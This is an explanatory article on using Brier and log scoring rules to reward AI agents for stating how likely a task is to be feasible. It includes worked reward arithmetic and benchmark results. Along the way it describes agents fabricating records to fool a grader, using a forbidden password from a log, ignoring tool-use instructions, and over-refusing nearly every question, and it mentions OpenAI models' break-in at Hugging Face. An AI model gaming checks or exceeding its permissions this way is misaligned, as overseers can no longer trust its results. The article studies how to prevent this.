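# Proper scoring rules for an AI agent's stated probability that its task can be done

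## Why a success-only reward gives an agent no reason to stop

A proper scoring rule scores a forecaster's stated probability so that the forecaster does best, on average, by stating what it believes. Glenn Brier published one of the oldest in 1950 to check probabilistic weather forecasts. A recent proposal is to use such rules in training AI agents. Before or during its work, the agent would state the probability that the task is possible, and part of its reward would depend on how close that number was to the truth.

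The proposal addresses a gap in how developers usually train agents. They reward only finished tasks, so an agent that correctly works out that a task is impossible and reports it gets the same reward as it would for failing.

### Agents, attempts and the success reward

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task by acting and then looking at the result. A coding agent opens a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. An attempt is one complete run at a task. It ends when the agent submits its work, gives up or runs out of steps. For example, in *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave their search agents at most 20 turns with a Wikipedia search tool for each question.

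Developers improve such agents by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. The agent makes many attempts at many tasks, and a grading program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely and actions that led to low rewards become less likely. Nobody has to mark individual steps as good or bad, but this means the reward carries nearly all the information about what the developers want. If they leave something out of the reward, the agent will learn it only by luck.

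The usual choice is the success reward, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding agent's change to a program earns 1 if it passes every test, both those that failed before the change and those that already passed, and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward "a standard recipe" for software engineering agents. They object that it treats a nearly correct change like a worthless one, and they give partial credit for passing some of the tests, with more weight on the hard ones. This measures more finely how much of the task the agent completed, but it still gives no credit for correctly reporting that the task can't be done.

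### Eleven records, of which five existed

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Suppose the agent finds the five within a few minutes, then searches the backups and logs and finds no trace of the other six, nor any gap where they might have been. The task is infeasible, meaning that no one, not even a better agent, could meet its requirements with the information, tools and permissions available.

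The agent can now stop honestly by handing over the five records and reporting that the other six never existed. It can keep searching until its steps run out. Or it can make up six plausible records and submit a file of eleven, which will pass if the grading program only counts rows.

| What the agent does | Reward if the task is infeasible | Reward if the task is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 |
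| Continues and fails the check | 0 | 0 |
| Continues and completes the task | cannot happen | 1 |
| Continues and passes the check wrongly | 1 | 1 |

The agent does not know which column it is in. Let *f* be the probability that the task is feasible, *s* the chance that continuing earns the 1 if it is, and *e* the chance that continuing earns the 1 by error if it is not. The expected reward for continuing is then

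*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *e*

and the expected reward for stopping is 0. Neither term in the sum can fall below 0, so continuing is always at least as good as stopping, and it is strictly better as soon as either term is above 0. Take an agent that is 95% sure that the six records never existed. With *f* = 0.05, *s* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.02, continuing is worth 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039. That is very little, but the honest stop is worth nothing.

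Even an agent that is certain the task is infeasible has a reason to continue. In that case *f* is 0 and continuing is worth *e*, which is 0.02, all of it from the chance of fooling the grading program. Fooling the program is the only behaviour that the success reward can reinforce on an infeasible task, and this seems a worse problem than the wasted effort.

Ordinary question answering has the same problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score, so a model does better by guessing. Mehul Damani says in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) that standard training gives the model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don’t know". But when an agent guesses, it acts, and it can make many guesses. In *The Hugging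 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns that contributed to its own models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### What the training procedure does with the tie

Because of how training uses rewards, a tie in the payoff table is more harmful than it might sound, even though an agent with nothing to gain from continuing could just as well stop. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive result makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

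Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts. If, in one such group, the agent searches for the eleven records to the end and fails ten times, stops honestly five times, and once submits invented records that pass, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The invented submission scores (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87. Every other attempt, including the five honest stops, scores (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about −0.26. One fabrication that passes is therefore enough for training to discourage honest stops as strongly as failed searches.

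If none of the 16 attempts passes, every reward is 0, so no reward differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore have good reason to remove such tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary test and filtered out questions on which every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. For the coding tasks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers ran the grading tests on a reference solution and discarded any task that failed validation, so every remaining task had at least one known solution.

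Filtering out infeasible tasks is sensible, but it means that an agent can finish training without meeting a task on which giving up was the right thing to do. Wherever persistence affected the outcome, it was rewarded. The habit may well carry over to infeasible tasks later, though none of these works tested this directly. The filter also misses some infeasible tasks. OpenAI concedes in an August 2026 technical report that faults in its infrastructure and the scale of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every problem has a solution by the intended route. An agent can learn only how to get a wrongful pass from the infeasible tasks that remain.

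There is some direct evidence that a model rarely gives up when giving up earns 0. The search agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, published in July 2026, ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and were allowed to answer "not enough information". After training with a reward of 0 for that answer, they gave it on 1.7% of test questions and answered about 49% incorrectly. A version first trained on 5,000 successful runs by a stronger model declined 1.2% and got about 44% wrong. These test questions did have answers, so the results show how agents behave when declining and failing earn the same reward, but bear only indirectly on infeasible tasks.

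Adding unanswerable questions to the training set gave inconsistent results in the same experiments. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch declined 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The agent with the head start declined 1.8% of test questions.

### What a cost per step changes

Time and computing power cost money, so a developer might subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each step. Let *c* be the penalty per step, *n* the number of further steps that continuing takes, and *p* the overall chance that continuing earns the reward of 1, the sum worked out above. Continuing is now worth *p* − *c* × *n* and stopping is worth 0, so the agent does better to stop whenever *p* is below the stopping threshold, *c* × *n*. With a penalty of 0.01 and 20 steps to go, the threshold is 0.2. The agent looking for the six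 missing records has a *p* of 0.039, so another 20 steps are worth 0.039 − 0.2 = −0.161, and it should stop.

A charge breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to keep its attempts short, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to be honest. Inventing six records takes no longer than writing a truthful report, so *n* is 0 for that choice and the charge drops out. The comparison is again 0.02 for inventing the records against 0 for stopping honestly.

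The step penalty is also the same for hard tasks as for infeasible ones. An agent with a 15% chance of finishing a difficult but feasible task faces the same threshold of 0.2, so it stops. In 15 of every 100 such cases, this is a false stop, because the attempt would have succeeded. The developer may accept this if steps are expensive. But the size of the penalty then determines how often the agent gives up, and that size doesn't depend on which tasks are possible.

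A penalty for extra steps gives an agent no reason to give up if it applies only to successes. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a tool-using agent earns the full reward for completing a task in up to 12 steps and loses 0.02 for each further step, down to a minimum reward of 0.3, so a success after 22 steps earns 0.8. An unfinished attempt loses nothing for its length and can still earn up to 0.3 in partial credit for actions that match the required ones. Apart from a separate deduction for repeating the same call, a long failure therefore never earns less than a short one. *Bench2Robust* states that its reward has "no positive term for correct abstention". The push to stop comes from written recovery rules and from impossible cases in the training.

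### Paying for a probability

The proposal adds the missing information to the reward. After searching the backups, the agent states its feasibility estimate, which is its probability that the task can be done, say 0.04. The training task's builder knows that only five records existed, so the true answer is 0. Under a scoring rule such as Brier's, which uses the squared distance between the estimate and the true answer, 0.04 scores very well and 0.9 would score badly. In a twin of the task where all eleven records existed, 0.9 would score well and 0.04 badly. The agent can now earn some reward for recognising an infeasible task, regardless of how the attempt turns out.

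An agent that gets a fixed reward for saying "impossible", like the set reward for breaking off in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), receives it whether or not the task was impossible. When Zhang and colleagues offered a reward of only 0.05 to an agent being trained from scratch, it ended up declining 99.9% of questions. If the agent is instead scored on a stated probability, a low number scores well when the task is infeasible but badly when it is feasible. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose fixing models that drift into refusing everything by requiring them to report their confidence, which is scored in this way alongside a reward for correct answers.

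But an accurate forecast doesn't by itself make the agent stop. The agent can state 0.04, collect the reward for an accurate forecast, and then submit six invented records for their 2% chance of earning the success reward of 1, because the payoff table still applies after the forecast. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on exactly what the stated probability refers to, since the chance that a task is feasible can differ greatly from the chance that this agent will complete it. It also depends on how the forecast score combines with the success reward, because an agent that earns both might accept less of one to get more of the other. Finally, it depends on whether agents that state better probabilities actually stop when they should and keep going when they should.

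## What the stated probability is about

A developer asks a coding agent to make a slow program run twice as fast and allows it 40 steps. At step 36 the developer asks for a probability, and the agent gives 0.05. If this means the task is probably impossible, the developer should change the request. If it means the agent isn't good enough, a better agent or a person should take over. If it means only that this attempt has reached a dead end, the developer can start again with the same agent.

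### Three probabilities

Let *h* be the history, which is the instruction plus everything the agent has done and seen so far. The 0.05 could be any of these conditional probabilities:

- *f* = P(someone could complete the task with the information, tools and permissions available | *h*)
- *r* = P(this agent would complete the task in a fresh attempt with a full budget | *h*)
- *p* = P(this agent will complete the task in the current attempt, with the steps it has left | *h*)

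The feasibility estimate is *f* and the success estimate is *p*. A third quantity, *r*, lies between them and is the success rate the agent should expect over many fresh attempts. A fresh attempt starts with no memory of the current one, so *h* matters for *r* only as evidence about the task. All three count only real completions, not attempts that wrongly pass the check.

Before the first step, *r* and *p* are the same number. They separate as the agent uses up its budget:

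| | Stuck after 36 of 40 steps | Nearly done after 36 of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, feasible for anyone | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| *r*, this agent in a fresh attempt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| *p*, this attempt | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In the middle column, the agent has spent most of its steps speeding up a part of the program that turned out not to matter. In the right-hand column, the program is already fast enough, but one test still fails.

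Nobody can complete an infeasible task, so neither *r* nor *p* can be higher than *f*. For the stuck agent, *r* is the chance that the task is feasible times the chance that the agent completes it if it is feasible, which is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. *r* can be higher or lower than *p*, since an attempt can go much better or worse than usual.

The stuck agent should decide whether to continue based on *p*, its chance of completing the task in the four steps it has left. At 0.01 per step, the penalty for those steps totals 0.04, so a 5% chance of a reward of 1 just about justifies taking them. If they fail, the agent should base its report on *f*, the probability that the task can be done at all. Since *f* would still be close to 0.9, a report that the task can't be done would be wrong about nine times in ten.

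Chen and colleagues also separate feasibility from success in their formal definitions. They define feasibility by the task alone, while success also depends on the model and the software that runs it. An agent can therefore be right to attempt a feasible task and still fail.

### Cases that test the definitions

A task can be feasible even when the agent has little chance of completing it. If a developer asks a small model to prove a theorem that mathematicians have already proved, *f* is 1 and *r* may be close to 0. The model may well be right to give up, but it should report that it couldn't find a proof rather than that none exists.

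An agent can see some blockers only after a tool call. In one kind of task that Chen and colleagues built, a shop's agent gets a request about an order, looks the order up and finds that it belongs to someone else. The task was infeasible from the start, but the agent could not know that before the lookup. If one such request in ten has such a blocker, the right estimate is 0.9 before the lookup and close to 0 once the lookup reveals the blocker. The 0.9 will score badly on this task, though it was the best forecast available. Chen and colleagues therefore mark the first moment when decisive evidence is available and define the right decision from that moment on.

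Contradictory instructions look simpler, because the agent can spot the problem before it does anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that an agent should sometimes decline, counts instructions as contradictory only if no sequence of actions could satisfy all of them. A request to ignore a usual policy doesn't count, because it is odd but still possible to satisfy. Even the paper's own example is arguable, since a traveller who is going to Paris on 20 April and asks for a flight leaving Paris the same day could land in the morning and fly out at night.

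Missing information makes this harder still. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request to send "the patient's record" that doesn't name the patient. The agent can't meet this request as written, but can easily do so if it may ask which patient. The developer has to decide whether the user's answers count as available information before anyone can say what *f* should be.

Suppose the only way to finish a task is to use a password left in a log file, which the agent isn't permitted to use. The definition of feasibility includes permissions, so the task is infeasible and *f* should be 0. But a grading program that checks only the final result will pass the attempt. The agent could then have an 80% chance of earning the success reward on a task it rightly considers infeasible. A developer who takes the label from the grading program would record the task as feasible and teach the agent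 that using the password is legitimate.

A feasibility estimate also needs a deadline. If a tool is down for an hour, a task that depends on it is infeasible if the agent must finish within ten minutes, but feasible if it can wait until the afternoon. The deadline doesn't matter in Liu and colleagues' test environments, where only the agent's own actions change anything, so a broken tool stays broken. They also count a tool failure as a reason to stop only if no other tool can do the job. If forwarding an email fails but the agent can read the message and send it as a new one, it should do that. An agent trained only on permanent failures might still learn to treat every outage as proof that the task can't be done.

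### What attempts can and cannot establish

To score a feasibility estimate, the developer needs a correct label for each training task, 1 if the task is feasible and 0 if it isn't. The easiest source is the record of past attempts. If any agent or person has completed the task by permitted means, the label is 1.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. Take the case where *f* is 0.9 and the agent completes a feasible task one time in three. After one failed attempt, Bayes' rule gives

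P(feasible | failed) = (0.9 × 2/3) / (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86

The failure lowers the estimate by only four percentage points. Ten independent failures seem to lower it much more. The chance of failing ten times on a feasible task is (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.017, so the same calculation gives an estimate of 0.0156 / 0.1156, or about 0.13.

But this assumes that the agent has a one-in-three chance on every feasible task. Suppose instead that it succeeds two times in three on half of the feasible tasks and never on the other half. Its overall success rate is still 0.9 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.3. Ten failures almost rule out the tasks it can do. The task is then either feasible but beyond the agent's skill, which had a prior probability of 0.45, or infeasible, which had a prior probability of 0.10. The probability that it is feasible is now 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, and further failures would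 barely change it.

If a developer labels a task infeasible whenever the agent fails it, the label measures the agent's skill. In this example, a single attempt would produce a label of 1 only 30% of the time, so the best forecast of the label is 0.3. The agent would learn to state its chance of success instead of the probability that the task can be done. The label would also change whenever the agent improved, and the agent could make a low forecast come true by failing on purpose.

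Repeated attempts give a good label for *r*. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, took 100 answers from a model to each question and used the fraction that were correct. These were questions with short answers, not agent tasks, so the history was just the question. If the true success rate is 0.3, the fraction from 100 answers has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046. A single answer gives only a 0 or a 1. In their comparison of the two labels for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trivia questions whose single answer was wrong had success rates anywhere between 0 and 1.

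Yang and colleagues prove an exact relation between scoring a forecast against the success rate and scoring it against single outcomes. For a forecast *x* that the model makes before it answers, the expected Brier score against one outcome is

(*x* − *r*)² + *r* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *r* = 0.3 and the forecast is also 0.3. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.3, for a squared error of 0.49, and 0 with probability 0.7, for a squared error of 0.09. The average is 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21. The first term in the formula is 0, so all of the 0.21 comes from the randomness of the outcome. With a forecast of 0.9, the average is 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57, which is the same 0.21 plus a first term of 0.6² = 0.36.

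The luck term doesn't contain *x*, so the best forecast is 0.3 either way. Agents can therefore be trained on one outcome per task, which gives a noisier label but avoids the very high cost of 100 full runs of a coding agent on every task. The best forecast is the same only if the forecast is made in advance. Once the model has seen its answer, its forecast should be the probability that this particular answer is right, just as the stuck agent should move from *r* to *p*.

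The distinction matters a lot in practice when a developer can run several attempts. An agent with *r* = 0.3 has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, another small open model. When they treated the known result of one answer as the success rate, the mean squared error was 0.054 for one try and 0.154 for 64 tries. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the success rate from the model's internal activity before the model answers. Its error was 0.047 for one try and 0.013 for 64.

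Asking the models to state their success rates worked well for gpt-oss-20b and badly for Qwen3-8B. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b's stated rates had a squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.237 for random numbers. Qwen3-8B's error on AIME was 0.409, worse than the 0.280 for random numbers.

### Making tasks impossible on purpose

A failure isn't a reliable 0, so developers have to build tasks that they know to be infeasible, as with the eleven records. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, automated this by removing tools. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 2,327 tasks from four public datasets, each with a fixed list of tools. For each task that all three models completed, they removed the tools that appeared in every successful attempt. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be infeasible.

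Three models may all use a tool that the task doesn't need, so two people with experience building such agents checked whether any remaining tool could do the job in a sample of 283 tasks. They confirmed that 268 were infeasible (94.7%, 95% confidence interval 91.4% to 96.8%). Of the 15 wrong labels, eight were for tasks where an equivalent tool remained. In one of these, the dictionary had been removed but the agent still had an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two others, the user's message already contained the fact the missing tool would have looked up. The checkers gave no clear reason for the other five.

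The method depends on the list of tools being closed, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that can search the internet for new tools might replace whatever the developer removed. Every task also began as one that three strong models could complete, so an agent trained on the set would learn to notice a missing tool but get little practice at telling an impossible task from a very hard one.

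Cheng and colleagues used the tasks to test nine models in May 2026. Each model had to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it, and stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best, but it continued on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks. Qwen3.5-9B continued on 73.9%. Continuing until failure used between 2.3 and 5 times as much text as stopping early. These rates measure what the models did rather than the probabilities they stated, so a model that noticed the missing tool and carried on anyway counts as having missed it.

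Having a second model plan the work before the first one acted lowered the rate to 2.6% in the best combination. But Cheng and colleagues tested these combinations only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that rejected every task would have scored 0%.

Their results also complicate the rule that success proves feasibility. They report that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 of the supposedly infeasible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B completed 678, and they suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public datasets. These counts are doubtful because they equal the number of tasks on which each model failed to stop, which would mean that no model ever failed a task it continued. The manual check of 100 such cases is more informative. In 91 of them, the model wrote a final answer without calling any of the required tools, although the instructions forbade it to replace a missing tool with its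 own knowledge. A developer who took a passing answer as proof of feasibility would mislabel those tasks, so the test for success has to cover how the agent got its answer.

### Pairs of tasks, and what "should decline" adds

A test set needs feasible tasks as well as infeasible ones, since an agent could do well on infeasible tasks alone by always stating 0. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks across 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the wording of the request, a piece of data in the environment, or a tool. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask a question. A program ran the intended tool calls for the first version to confirm that they worked. A language model from a different company than the one that wrote the tasks looked for counterexamples to the claim that the agent shouldn't act in the second.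 Three people then rated a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94, 96 and 98 well designed.

Scoring rules work well on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, where one task is feasible and the other is not. An agent that states 0.9 for both has squared errors of 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. Stating 0.5 for both gives 0.25, the lowest average possible when both tasks get the same number. To score below 0.25, the agent has to respond to the detail that differs.

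In their own test, published in July 2026, Liu and colleagues gave agents paired versions of each task and counted a pair as correct only if the agent acted in one version and declined in the other. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of the pairs right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should decline. They did best when a tool was missing (67% of pairs) and worst when two sources of information conflicted (28%). Each model ran each task only once, and the margin of error was about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

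A developer can't use these pairs directly as labels for *f*, because an agent should sometimes decline a task that it can do. One of the eight kinds of problem in the benchmark is a request with serious consequences and no sign that the user has thought about them, such as posting the user's salary details to a company chat channel. The agent has the tools to do this. If the developer labels it 0, the agent learns to forecast whether acting is wise rather than whether it can do the task. Of the eight kinds, only contradictory instructions, missing tools and broken tools without a substitute clearly fit the definition of an infeasible task. Chen and colleagues' labels are also broader than this definition, since they count an underspecified request as infeasible.

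### What a wrong label does to the best forecast

In training, the developer applies the scoring rule to the label, so the agent scores best by stating the probability that the label is 1. If some labels are wrong, that probability is

*f* × P(label is 1 | feasible) + (1 − *f*) × P(label is 1 | infeasible)

which equals *f* only if the errors happen to cancel out.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training tasks, 500 labeled 1 and 500 labeled 0. The 1s are all correct, but 6% of the 0s are wrong, which is close to the 5.3% that Cheng and colleagues' checkers found. Then 30 of the tasks labeled 0 are feasible, which brings the number of feasible tasks to 530. A feasible task is labeled 1 with probability 500 / 530, or 0.943, and an infeasible task is never labeled 1. An agent that believes its task is feasible with probability *f* therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 0.943 × *f*.

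An agent that knows nothing about a particular task should believe it is feasible with probability 0.53, but will score best by stating 0.50. An agent that knows a task is feasible will score best by stating 0.943. Stating 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.057, the chance that the label is wrong, while stating 0.943 gives 0.943 × 0.057² + 0.057 × 0.943², or about 0.054. The gain is small, but training will push the agent towards it.

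The labelling errors in Cheng and colleagues' sample didn't fall on feasible tasks at random, so the developer can't ignore them or correct for them by dividing each estimate by 0.943. More than half were on tasks where a tool was missing but another tool could do the same job. If an agent learns to recognise this pattern, the label it sees there is always 0, so the report with the best expected score is 0, even when the agent has found the substitute and knows that the task can be done. Dividing that report by 0.943 still gives 0. If the agent then used its estimates to decide when to stop, it would stop on tasks that it could have finished with the substitute.

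## How the Brier and log scores reward an honest probability

The agent looking for eleven records is halfway through the backups. Its belief, *b*, is that there is a 30% chance the task is feasible. It has to state a probability, *x*, which the developer will compare with the task's label, *y*, which is 1 for feasible or 0 for infeasible. A scoring rule is a formula that turns *x* and *y* into a score. The rule is proper if, for every *b*, no *x* has a better expected score than *x* = *b*. It is strictly proper if every other *x* has a worse expected score.

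Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule under which a forecaster couldn't gain by being dishonest, and John McCarthy with the first clear definition of a proper scoring rule, in 1956. Authors differ on whether to treat a score as a loss or a reward. The derivations below use losses, which a developer can turn into rewards by putting a minus sign in front. Multiplying the score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the label, doesn't change which probability is best to state.

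### Deriving the two scores

The Brier loss is (*x* − *y*)². The agent expects a label of 1 with probability *b*, for a loss of (1 − *x*)², and a label of 0 with probability 1 − *b*, for a loss of *x*². Its expected loss is

*b* × (1 − *x*)² + (1 − *b*) × *x*²

Multiplying out the brackets gives *b* − 2*bx* + *bx*² + *x*² − *bx*², and the two *bx*² terms cancel:

*b* − 2*bx* + *x*²

Adding and subtracting *b*² turns this into

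*b* × (1 − *b*) + (*x* − *b*)²

As in Yang and colleagues' formula for success rates, the agent can't change the first term. The second term is 0 only when *x* = *b*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log loss is −ln *x* if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is 0, where ln is the natural logarithm. I. J. Good proposed it in 1952. The expected loss is

−*b* × ln *x* − (1 − *b*) × ln(1 − *x*)

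To find the lowest point, take the slope with respect to *x*:

−*b*/*x* + (1 − *b*)/(1 − *x*) = (*x* − *b*) / (*x* × (1 − *x*))

The denominator is positive for any *x* between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative below *b* and positive above it. The loss falls until *x* reaches *b* and then rises, which makes the log score strictly proper too. It also splits into a part that the agent can't avoid and a part that it can:

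[−*b* × ln *b* − (1 − *b*) × ln(1 − *b*)] + [*b* × ln(*b*/*x*) + (1 − *b*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *x*))]

The first bracket is the expected loss from an honest report. The second is the extra expected loss from reporting a different probability, and it is 0 when *x* = *b*.

For the agent with a belief of 0.3, the two rules give these expected losses:

| Number stated | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
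| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 0.30 | unlimited |

When a task has a 30% chance of being feasible, stating 0.3 gives the best expected score under both rules. Rounding down to 0 is a modest mistake under the Brier score, but no mistake is worse under the log score, because the task turns out to be feasible in 30% of such cases and the loss is then unlimited.

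Brier scores from different papers aren't always on the same scale. When a question has several possible outcomes, researchers usually add up the squared errors for all of them, as *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does for forecasts of news events. This doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the honest 0.3 would have an expected score of 0.42 instead of 0.21.

### Why the distance to the label won't do

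It would be simpler to charge the agent the plain distance between its number and the label, without squaring it. The expected loss is then *b* × (1 − *x*) + (1 − *b*) × *x*, which simplifies to

*b* + (1 − 2*b*) × *x*

The expected loss is a straight line in *x*, so its lowest point is always at one end. With a belief of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.4*x*. Stating 0.3 gives a loss of 0.42 and stating 0 gives 0.30, so the agent should state 0. It should also state 0 if its belief is 0.03 or 0.49, but 1 if its belief is above 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that a closely related rule is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

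They also prove exactly which rules are proper, building on work by McCarthy and by Leonard Savage, who published his version in 1971. The result is easier to see on a graph with the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. If the agent states 0.9 whatever it believes, its expected Brier reward is a straight line that rises from −0.81 at a belief of 0 to −0.01 at a belief of 1. If it states 0.3, the line falls from −0.09 to −0.49. Each probability the agent could state has its own line.

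At any belief, the agent does best by choosing the line that is highest there. For the Brier score, the highest points form a bowl-shaped curve, which is 0 at beliefs of 0 and 1 and −0.25 at a belief of 0.5. Each line touches this curve only where the belief equals the stated number. If an agent believes 0.3 but states 0.9, its expected score is 0.36 below the curve, which is the (*x* − *b*)² from the derivation.

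Gneiting and Raftery's theorem is that this works for any bowl and that every proper rule comes from one, leaving aside some technical conditions on infinite scores. In mathematical terms the bowl is a convex function, *G*, with slope *G*′. The reward for stating *x* is

- *G*(*x*) + (1 − *x*) × *G*′(*x*) if the label is 1
- *G*(*x*) − *x* × *G*′(*x*) if the label is 0

With *G*(*x*) = −*x* × (1 − *x*), the slope is 2*x* − 1 and the two rewards are −(1 − *x*)² and −*x*², which is the Brier score. With *G*(*x*) = *x* × ln *x* + (1 − *x*) × ln(1 − *x*), the rewards are ln *x* and ln(1 − *x*), which is the log score. *G* must be bowl-shaped because the highest of a set of straight lines always forms a convex curve, as Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*.

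Under the plain distance, the lines showing average score against belief all cross at a belief of 0.5, and only the lines for stated probabilities of 0 and 1 are ever highest. The best average scores therefore form a V. A rule that gives 1 point for a number on the correct side of 0.5 and 0 points otherwise also produces a V, and it is proper but not strictly proper. An agent with a belief of 0.3 averages 0.7 points for any number below 0.5, so it can't do better than stating 0.3, but it would do just as well stating 0.1. For a rule to be strictly proper, the curve of best average scores must have no straight sections.

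An honest agent's expected score is lowest when its probability is 0.5 and rises toward 0 and 1, so the agent can also raise it by finding out more before stating a probability. If one more lookup would settle whether the six records ever existed, the expected Brier loss would fall from 0.21 to 0. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, the lookup would be worthwhile if it took fewer than 21 steps. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that a forecaster's shortfall is the sum of the loss from what it failed to find out and the loss from what it failed to report accurately.

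### Close to 0 and 1

On a blocked task, a well-informed agent's feasibility estimate should be close to 0, and the two rules differ most there. For an agent with a belief of 0.01, the extra expected loss from stating another number is

| Number stated | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | unlimited |

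An error of 0.04 in the stated probability raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0016, whatever the agent believes. The expected log penalty rises by 0.025 if the agent believes 0.01 and states 0.05, but by only 0.003 if it believes 0.5 and states 0.54. The Brier score therefore gives an agent hardly any incentive to distinguish 0.01 from 0.05, and training noise could easily obscure such a small difference in penalty.

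The difference between the two scores can matter when deciding whether to stop. Suppose someone continues whenever the stated probability of success is above a threshold *q*, where success is worth 1 and continuing uses resources worth *q*. Continuing an attempt that fails loses *q*, and stopping one that would have succeeded loses 1 − *q*. Adding up these losses with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier loss. Weighting each threshold by 1/(*q* × (1 − *q*)) instead gives the log loss. Gneiting and Raftery take this interpretation of scoring rules from Mark Schervish, who published it in 1989.

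The log score's weight is 26 at the stuck coding agent's threshold of 0.04 and 4 at a threshold of 0.5. A developer whose agents face low thresholds has some reason to prefer the log score.

Wrong labels are a reason to prefer the Brier score. In Cheng and colleagues' sample, the 15 errors were feasible tasks labeled 0. An agent that found the substitute tool and stated 0.999 would lose 0.998 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score. The log score would take away about the same total for 690 blocked tasks on which the agent honestly stated 0.01.

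Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the choice of rule can reverse a comparison between agents. For example, if 1% of a large set of tasks that look blocked are feasible, an agent that states 0 for every task has an average Brier loss of 0.010, and an agent that states 0.10 has 0.018. Under the log score, the first agent's loss is infinite and the second's is 0.13. If both agents believe the probability is 0.01, neither is reporting honestly. Strict properness guarantees that an agent stating 0.01 would beat both, but it doesn't determine which of the two ranks higher.

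Training can't use an infinite loss, so developers limit the log score. One way is to count the probability given to what happened as at least 0.01, but Ye and colleagues note that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. An agent that believes 0.02 and says so has an expected loss of 0.098. If it states 0 instead, it loses nothing when the label is 0 and 4.6 when the label is 1, for an expected loss of 0.092. With this floor, an agent lowers its expected loss by rounding down to 0 whenever its belief is below about 0.027.

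Restricting the numbers the agent may state is safer. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, asked their model for a percentage between 1 and 99. An agent that believes the probability is 0.02 then does best by stating 2%, and it has to round only beliefs outside the permitted range.

### Getting a number out of the text

A language model writes its estimate as text, so a program has to find the number before scoring it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), the program looked for a probability between 0 and 1, so an answer of "1" meant certainty. In Bereket and Leskovec's format, the same answer meant 1%. A model that confuses the two formats can get the worst possible score for an excellent forecast.

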